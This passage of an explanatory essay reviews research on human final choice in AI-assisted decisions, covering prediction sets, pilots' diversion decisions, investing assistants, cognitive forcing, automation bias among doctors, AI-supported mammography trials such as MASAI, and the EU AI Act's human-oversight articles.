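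The 2022 paper tested this only on simulated experts. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then reported an experiment in which 2,751 people labelled blurry pictures of animals, vehicles and household objects, with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier 85%. In the strict version, people had to choose from the system's list, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and give any label.

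The strict version was more accurate than the lenient one at every competitive setting, even though the lenient version lets people correct the list when it omits the right label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that people using the lenient version rarely found the right label when it was missing from the list. More often, the right label was on the list and they failed to choose it. This explanation is incomplete, because some of those failures were wrong choices from within the list, which the strict version would not have prevented. The difference in accuracy is better evidence for the strict version, but it comes from one task, with online recruits who were on average less accurate than the classifier. Experts who know more than their software might make better use of "Other".

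### When the right option is missing

Under the strict rule, a person whose list lacks the right answer is certain to fail. Some would have failed anyway, but others would have been right without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call the failures of this second group counterfactual harm.

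Designers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. They collect people's unaided answers and count the cases where the person was right but the list would have left the right answer out. The estimate assumes that shortening a list never causes a person to miss a right answer still on it, which nobody can check directly. Designers can then set a limit on harm and rule out any list setting that would exceed it.

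When the group applied this method to the picture task, every setting that removed labels caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy did not keep harm within a 1% limit. A hospital that wanted to keep harm very rare would therefore have to accept lower average accuracy from its doctors. The method also treats all errors as equally bad, which doctors would not.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out another limit of prediction sets. A 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets may omit the right answer much more often for some kinds of patient than for others. They also object to judging decisions only by how often they turn out to be correct, partly because some errors do more harm than others. A doctor looking at a photo of a skin condition may do well to follow up a possible melanoma even when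 psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much more harmful. A shortlist built only from probabilities ignores this difference in harm and could leave melanoma out.

The wildfire rule accounts better for some mistakes being worse than others, because it ranks actions by their expected results rather than labels by their likelihood. This is possible because the game has a single score that everyone accepts. In a real fire, someone would first have to decide how many hectares of forest are worth one house, or how much danger to a crew is acceptable. If the AI's scores leave out something that matters, the list of options won't reflect it, and the person choosing from the list can't select an action it excludes.

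The harm from one bad exclusion also depends on the task. The wildfire player gets a new list at the next step and may be able to limit the damage, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may not see that patient again for months.

### Is it still a human final choice?

The wildfire system satisfies the first section's rule of human final choice, because it puts out no fire until a player clicks. There are good reasons to accept that this is enough. People nearly always choose from limited options, as the refund clerk did. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to the automatic systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions in flight, and few people would say the pilot is no longer flying the plane. Choosing between two or three serious options probably also takes more thought than approving one.

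The case against the restricted list is that the rule is supposed to protect people from the AI's errors, and the list lets them correct only some. The player can correct the AI when it ranks the remaining tiles badly, but not when it has removed the right one. The list may sometimes contain a single tile, which leaves the player with no choice and less power than a clerk with a reject button. It would also be unfair to hold someone fully responsible for a result when the software had blocked the better option. On balance, the restricted list technically satisfies the rule but gives only part of its protection, so a shop or hospital that reports "a human chose" should also report which options the AI had removed.

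One remedy is to let people choose outside the AI's options. A footnote in the 2022 paper grants that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. But people would then have to judge when to distrust the AI, which the design was meant to make unnecessary, and the "Other" button lowered accuracy. Requiring some effort to override the system, such as writing down a reason, might limit overrides to the cases that warrant them. Neither the picture experiment nor the wildfire experiment tested such a requirement.

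Another remedy is to reverse the order. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) builds on a design in which the person first proposes a set of plausible answers and the AI then revises it. The AI may add answers the person missed and remove others, but if the person's set contained the right answer, the AI must keep it with high probability. This gives the person a part in generating the options and limits how often the AI discards a correct judgement, but it requires more work for every case. The output is still a set, so someone has to make the final choice.

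## Evaluating: pilots choosing where to divert

Once several options are available, someone has to compare them. Airline pilots do this when they divert, which means choosing another airport because an engine has failed, a passenger is ill or the planned airport has shut. Many airlines train pilots to make such decisions with a procedure called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen marks a pause for thought before deciding.

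Gathering the facts takes the longest, because the weather, the runway data and the notices about closures come from different sources. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put all of this in one table on a tablet and compared four versions of the display. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines took part, eight for each version. Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 and thought aloud through three emergencies:

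- **Engine failure** after take-off from Geneva. The system favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was a good choice.
- **Heart attack** on board, over the sea between Tenerife and Munich. The system favoured Casablanca, the closest airport, though the researchers expected pilots to prefer staying in Europe.
- **Closure of Hamburg**, the destination, about an hour before landing. The system favoured Hanover, which looked fine in the table. But Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg, so other flights would be heading there too, and the system had no data on traffic.

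The researchers recorded which airport each pilot chose, why, and how long the decision took. They counted a pilot as overreliant if the pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency | Overreliant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | no display | plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | no display | table ranked by the AI, up to three airports recommended, problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
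| Continuous hints | table with possible problems highlighted | same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | as for continuous hints | as for recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The "AI" was a scoring formula tuned by hand, but it weighed so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why it preferred one airport over another. The researchers had told everyone that it ignored anything not in the table.

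Only the recommendations version produced significantly more overreliance than the baseline. With eight pilots in each group, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that adding hints to recommendations reduces overreliance.

The results for hints alone are even less encouraging if we count only the pilots who gave traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover. Five did so in the baseline group, two with recommendations, three with hints and five with both. Some of the others avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin. The hints also created a bias. They marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and pilots who considered the runway perfectly usable still found the red hard to ignore.

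### The same diversion, forward and backward

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by the direction in which pilots reason. In forward reasoning, a pilot starts from the facts and works towards an answer, while in backward reasoning the pilot starts from the system's answer. Holmberg and colleagues warn about backward reasoning. Here is how a pilot might handle the Hamburg closure each way.

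Backward:

1. The tablet recommends Hanover.
2. The pilot checks Hanover's runway, weather and fuel margin, and finds nothing wrong.
3. The pilot diverts to Hanover.

Forward:

1. Hamburg has shut, there is plenty of fuel, and the passengers still need to get to Hamburg.
2. Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf are all possible.
3. Every other flight to Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and most crews will think of Hanover first.
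4. Berlin has a damp runway but is otherwise fine, so the pilot diverts there.

The backward check can fail even when pilots do it carefully, because it covers only the facts the system displays. The only two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options.

A recommendation can still be useful to someone who reasons forward. In the heart attack scenario, many pilots with hints had picked an airport in case they needed to land quickly, before they knew what would go wrong. Six of the eight pilots who had both hints and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone.

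This may also have saved time. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, summarise the experiment by saying that only recommendations combined with continuous hints led to faster decisions. The detailed results are more mixed:

- After the engine failure, all three AI versions were faster than the baseline, by 85 to 119 seconds, with no significant difference between them.
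- In the heart attack scenario, the combination was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, but this fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073). No other difference was significant.
- After the Hamburg closure, when nobody was in a hurry, the versions took about equally long.

So the claim about speed is based on one comparison in one scenario. More surprisingly, pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone, although saving time is a common reason to offer recommendations.

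### Neither blind trust nor constant review

Zhang and Reicherts also describe a separate study in which pilots said they would not blindly trust an AI's recommendations, but rejected the idea of reviewing every one.

To check whether the recommended airport, Hanover, is the best choice, a pilot has to compare it with the others, which is most of the original decision. Reviewing the recommendation properly therefore saves little work, and a pilot who skips the review has only the system's accuracy to rely on. The review is also hardest when the situation is complicated and the crew is busiest.

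Other tasks show a similar pattern. Zhang and Reicherts report that in two of their own studies, people often relied on recommendations sensibly in easy decisions but much too heavily in difficult ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

Zhang and colleagues propose process-oriented support as an alternative. Designers first find out which part of the decision people struggle with, then build the AI to help with that part. For pilots, that part was gathering information. Thirty of the 32 said the greatest benefit was the quick overview, which even the baseline provided. All of them accepted the hints, but they disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.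 Process-oriented support can still include recommendations, since a pilot who already knows the surrounding airports can check them quickly.

### Writing your own plan first

For investors, the difficult part may be noticing what their plan has missed. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most with investing experience, build a portfolio from 31 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and hold many companies. The task was to invest for a cautious 40-year-old over about ten years, so spreading the money widely was a sensible aim.

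Each participant used two assistants, both running on GPT-4o, in random order. When participants pressed a button, RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants wrote down which trades they intended to make and why, and the assistant then inserted comments into their text. For example, one participant had planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds, and ExtendAI commented that the two had different focuses.

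| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of trades | 5.95 | 5.19 |
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred by | 11 people | 10 people |

With ExtendAI, people made fewer trades and spread their money slightly better across countries but slightly worse across industries. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and the researchers did not test them for significance. They interpret the fewer trades as a sign that people better understood the weaknesses of their portfolios.

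Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people felt less ownership of decisions made with RecommendAI and blamed it when the portfolio did badly. They base this mainly on the gap between people's confidence beforehand and their satisfaction afterwards, but they say the gap could also reflect overreliance.

ExtendAI took twice as long, and people found writing the plan tiring. About half still preferred ExtendAI, which is some evidence against the objection that users will always choose the easier tool. One participant admitted following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it", while others complained that ExtendAI only commented on what they had written and gave no new ideas. But the researchers recruited most of the group through their own contacts and mailing lists, and people who volunteer for a 90-minute study about investing may enjoy thinking about it more than most.

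### Evidence for and against every answer

ExtendAI comments on one plan, whereas *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a system that gives evidence for and against whichever answers the person wants to consider, without necessarily recommending any. Miller calls this evaluative AI and introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what supports it and what doesn't. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three out of more than 100 people chose Bluster. The investors' even split is probably a better guide to preferences, because they had used both kinds of assistant.

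Miller's main example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three likely ones. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. An ordinary explanation would have justified only the system's preferred diagnosis.

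Le, Miller and others carried out the first controlled comparison of this idea with two common alternatives. In Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system measured evidence with a formula called weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(feature | this price band) / P(feature | the other bands) ]

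If 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 30% of the others do, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so a fireplace is evidence for a high price. A feature with a negative weight is evidence against a high price.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three price bands but no prediction.

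| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence for all bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group also scored slightly better on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. The group took no longer than the others, although Miller had expected this kind of support to require more mental effort.

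These results depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. The researchers chose the houses so that it was wrong about half of them. Compared with the group that saw predictions, the evaluative group agreed with the AI about 21 percentage points less often when it was wrong, but disagreed with it about 7 points more often when it was right. If those rates stayed the same, the evaluative group would choose more wrong answers than the prediction group when the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. People might rely more on a better AI, but the advantage of evaluative support probably shrinks as the AI improves.

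Even when the prediction is hidden, people can often work it out from the evidence, because when the price bands are equally common, the AI predicts the band with the highest total weight. In a follow-up study, the evidence for one house pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in the evaluative group chose that band, although the house had sold for a high price.

A newer test was less favourable on accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. People took an average of 48.5 seconds when they explored evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and neither kind of support beat having no AI.

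The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes a person accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher c means the person demands more evidence. The average was about 1.16 without AI. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what accompanied them, while evidence without a recommendation left it about the same. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation did not prevent the drop, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible.

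Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because a test of accuracy alone would miss it. A forensic analyst whose threshold falls will accuse more innocent people. But the people without AI were already very cautious in this task, so a lower threshold also meant missing fewer real themes. Whether the lower threshold is harmful depends on which mistake is worse.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing is an older and simpler approach, in which the design makes people stop and think before accepting a recommendation. Medicine already used such interruptions, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". They are a form of the deliberate friction that Holmberg and colleagues recommend.

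Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about which ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

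When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people followed it in 48% of answers with cognitive forcing, compared with 64% in the comparison groups. Forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

Across all questions, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). With forcing, people caught more of the AI's mistakes, so they must also have gotten more questions wrong when the AI was right. Forcing therefore makes most sense where following a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

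People also tended to dislike whatever made them more careful. Those who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong, although average preference ratings did not differ significantly with and without forcing. Miller objects that cognitive forcing adds a pause before the AI's opinion but is still Bluster, because the person gets no help with any answer except the AI's.

The benefit also varied with people's "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people both high and low in need for cognition got better at spotting the ingredient to replace, but only those high in it got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute. A company that adds such prompts for all its staff may therefore give the most help to those who already enjoy effortful thinking.

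Later results are mixed:

- *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried showing only part of an explanation, so that people had to work out the rest. In tasks on shortest paths and on spelling and grammar, this reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.
- *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.
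- Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding questions about what would happen if a step changed did not help further.

The last result is encouraging for co-planning because people in the plan-then-execute experiment readily accepted plans that merely looked complete. But users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than the ones about assumptions, so a company that chose its prompts based on customer feedback would probably pick the weaker kind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends that designers measure how well people recover from errors as well as how much they trust the system, and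 concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

### First answers and short deadlines

Holmberg and colleagues point out that making people answer first can commit them to their own view. Some of the investors who had worked out a detailed plan before consulting ExtendAI dismissed its comments. One called them "noise" but later conceded that they might not have been. Another looked for sentences that confirmed the plan. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who gave their own reading first and then used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

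ExtendAI seemed to help most when people had a rough idea but were still weighing it. A designer could therefore ask users for a first thought and their reasons for doubting it, rather than a finished answer. Reicherts and colleagues allowed only one round of feedback, which encouraged people to finish their plans before asking for it.

A deadline makes the problem worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments in which people with less time stuck more closely to whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the AI's, and even if the AI's was wrong. In a third experiment, people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when they saw the AI's recommendation first. This is an argument against forcing people to answer first in an emergency.

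Mastrianni and colleagues then tested 35 medical providers on simulated cases of injured children, with a countdown running. Compared with no AI, a display that summarised the patient's information did not significantly improve decisions, but the same display with a recommendation at the end did. The difference between the two displays was not significant. Even among answers that providers settled on before the recommendation was due, accuracy was higher in the recommendation condition (64% against 55%), so the recommendation itself probably explains only part of the gain. In about a third of cases, providers had answered and moved on before it appeared.

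The continuous hints in the cockpit avoid some of this conflict by letting pilots do the thinking before they are in a hurry. The hints worked best when the emergency resembled what the pilot had planned for, as in the heart attack scenario. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so they had to work out again which airports were close. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. This preparation helped little, because they had plenty of time and needed an airport near Hamburg with room for one more plane.

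## Deciding: doctors with the final say

After comparing the options, a pilot still has to pick an airport, and a doctor still has to sign a diagnosis. Hospitals that use AI usually leave this final choice to a human, assuming that a trained professional will catch the system's mistakes. Several trials have tested this assumption, some by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose.

### When the advice is wrong

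Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

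Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
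| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, and if the doctors did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large.

Doctors in the second group received three bad recommendations and went without three good ones, so part of the gap may reflect missing help rather than automation bias. The trial had no group working without AI to separate the two effects. Studies with an unaided comparison suggest that bad advice also lowers accuracy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from a study by Jabbour and colleagues. A systematically biased AI lowered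 clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%, and showing them explanations of its predictions did not significantly help.

Experience only partly protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real screening software probably isn't wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment shows how strongly advice can sway a radiologist but gives very little evidence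 of how often it does so in a clinic.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a newer trial, tried to help doctors spot the errors. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

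The traffic light showed the average of ratings from three other language models. So the improvement came partly from AI systems checking another AI system, with the doctor acting on the result. This may work less well outside a trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for other models to make them too. When a model makes its own mistake, models with similar training may make the same one and rate it green.

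### When the advice is right

A doctor with the final say can also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. But GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so the doctors who could use it gained almost none of that advantage.

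That comparison somewhat favors the AI, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to do that work, and may not know which facts matter until a diagnosis comes to mind.

Combining people with AI has had similarly disappointing results well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations; 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23), so there was no complementarity on average.

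Two patterns in these results matter for the doctor's role:

- In tasks where people had to decide something, combining them with an AI led to losses (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it was not clearly different from zero and came from only about a tenth of the results.
- Where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

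The experiments predate most trials of language models in medicine, but the later evidence is mostly consistent with them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved how doctors managed patients, as well as work suggesting that doctors gain more when they have AI training or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow.

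In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about other ways to combine people and AI.

### Other ways to combine a doctor and an AI

Medical researchers have tried at least four arrangements:

- **AI first:** the doctor sees the AI's answer together with the case, then decides.
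- **Doctor first:** the doctor records an answer, sees the AI's, and may then change it. This is the answer-first form of cognitive forcing.
- **Independent readings:** the doctor and the AI judge the case separately. If they disagree, a second doctor who knows neither answer settles it.
- **AI sorting:** the AI determines how many doctors look at each case, or whether any doctor does.

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three using four sets of past cases. Fourteen radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, 44 medical professionals classified electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos of the gut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

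| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| AI first | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Doctor first | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Independent readings | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

Independent readings, which involve the least contact between doctor and AI, were the most accurate in three of the four studies, although their lead over doctor-first readings was not significant for the spine X-rays. This pattern makes sense if contact lets a wrong suggestion mislead someone.

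In three studies, doctors who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did worse than the AI alone. On the knee scans, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they improved by only one point after seeing its answers. They may have held on to their first answers, as some of the investors did.

The mathematics of independent readings is simple if each case has two possible answers and the readers' errors are unrelated. The final answer is right whenever at least two of the three readers (two doctors and the AI) would have been right. If each doctor is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, then

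accuracy = H² + 2HA(1 − H)

Here H² is the chance that both doctors are right, and the other term is the chance that exactly one of them is right and the AI is also right. For the knee scans, H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, which gives 0.58 + 0.29 = 0.87. This matches the study's result.

The formula also shows when to avoid this arrangement. It beats a single doctor whenever the AI is right more than half the time. But it beats the AI alone only if

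A < H² / (H² + (1 − H)²)

When doctors are right 76% of the time, the limit for the AI's accuracy is about 91%. The ECG readers were right 54% of the time, which puts the limit at only 58%. Their AI was right 70% of the time, so letting two readers outvote it lowered accuracy. As AI systems improve and doctors' accuracy stays the same, AI will pass this limit on more tasks.

Much of the benefit comes from having several opinions and would exist without any AI. If we replace the AI in the formula with a third radiologist who is 76% accurate, the result is still 85%. The AI's main advantage is that it is cheap. On the knee scans it agreed with the first doctor 68% of the time, so only about a third of the cases would need a second doctor.

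Nobody in these studies used the independent arrangement. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing pairs of doctors from the recorded answers. In the endoscopy study, the simulation gave 85%, below the 89% their formula predicted, probably because doctors tend to misread the same videos. The ECG study put different people in the AI-first and doctor-first groups, and only the doctor-first group gave an unaided answer, so some of that large gap could reflect who was in each group.

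Breast screening already works in a similar way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists in Germany read each set of mammograms independently, and a conference discusses the case if either finds it suspicious. The ScreenTrustCAD trial added AI to double reading as a third independent reader whose results the radiologists could not see. Scans that the AI scored above a set risk level went to the conference even if both radiologists had passed them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. However, it adds work, and most screening programmes are short of radiologists.

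### Sorting the scans

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. The software scored each woman's mammograms for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

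The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to the two groups. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results after two years of follow-up. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after an examination that found nothing.

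| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers with AI could be due to chance, although the headline on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the interval cancer rates in the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI made the rate no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

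Screening with AI was followed by 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 without AI. Together with the sensitivity percentages, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI therefore led to 76 more cancers being found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next round, in which case AI found them earlier. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Two years of follow-up is not enough to determine how many belong to each group.

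MASAI is still the best evidence that a doctor and an AI can work well together in real practice, and a radiologist made the final decision in every case. However, the gain came from the whole system, and the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas. It also did not test how often a lone radiologist wrongly agreed with a low score.

### Scans that no doctor reads

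A Spanish trial let the AI decide most cases alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) reports applying two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI declared low-risk scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, missing the trial's target for limiting recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Detection and recall rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the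 breast in layers.

There is a good argument for letting the AI clear such scans. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening can find, and the share is presumably much smaller among scans with a low AI score. A radiologist reading them would look at hundreds of normal images in a row, and people do that kind of monitoring badly. The meta-analysis also suggests that where an AI is more accurate than a person, giving the person the final say tends to make the result worse. Radiologists could better spend the time on difficult scans or on women waiting for a biopsy.

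One reply is that the software's mistakes could go unnoticed for longer. A radiologist who reads every scan has at least a chance of noticing that the software has gone wrong, perhaps after a hospital installs a new scanner. If the AI alone clears two thirds of the scans, a fault could affect thousands of women before the interval cancers begin to appear. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but finding rare errors takes a large sample. If one cleared scan in 1,000 contained a visible cancer, a sample of 2,000 would include about two such scans.

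The extra cancers in the Spanish trial must have come from the scans that radiologists read, since a scan cleared by the AI leads to no diagnosis. The trial therefore doesn't show that leaving scans unread finds more cancer. A programme could give its radiologists the same support on the scans they read and still have one person read the rest, as MASAI did. The benefit of removing that person is the time saved, which a programme has to weigh against the cancers they would have caught.

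Researchers in both trials are cautious. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the Swedish results do "not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", and Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for more work on the legal and safety questions. The case for automation seems strongest in organised screening, where the question is narrow and missed cancers eventually appear in a cancer registry. It is much weaker for a chatbot that suggests diagnoses for any patient, because usually nobody counts how often it is wrong.

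### What EU law asks

European law mostly relies on a person being able to step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
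- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 adds a duty for organisations that use such systems, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

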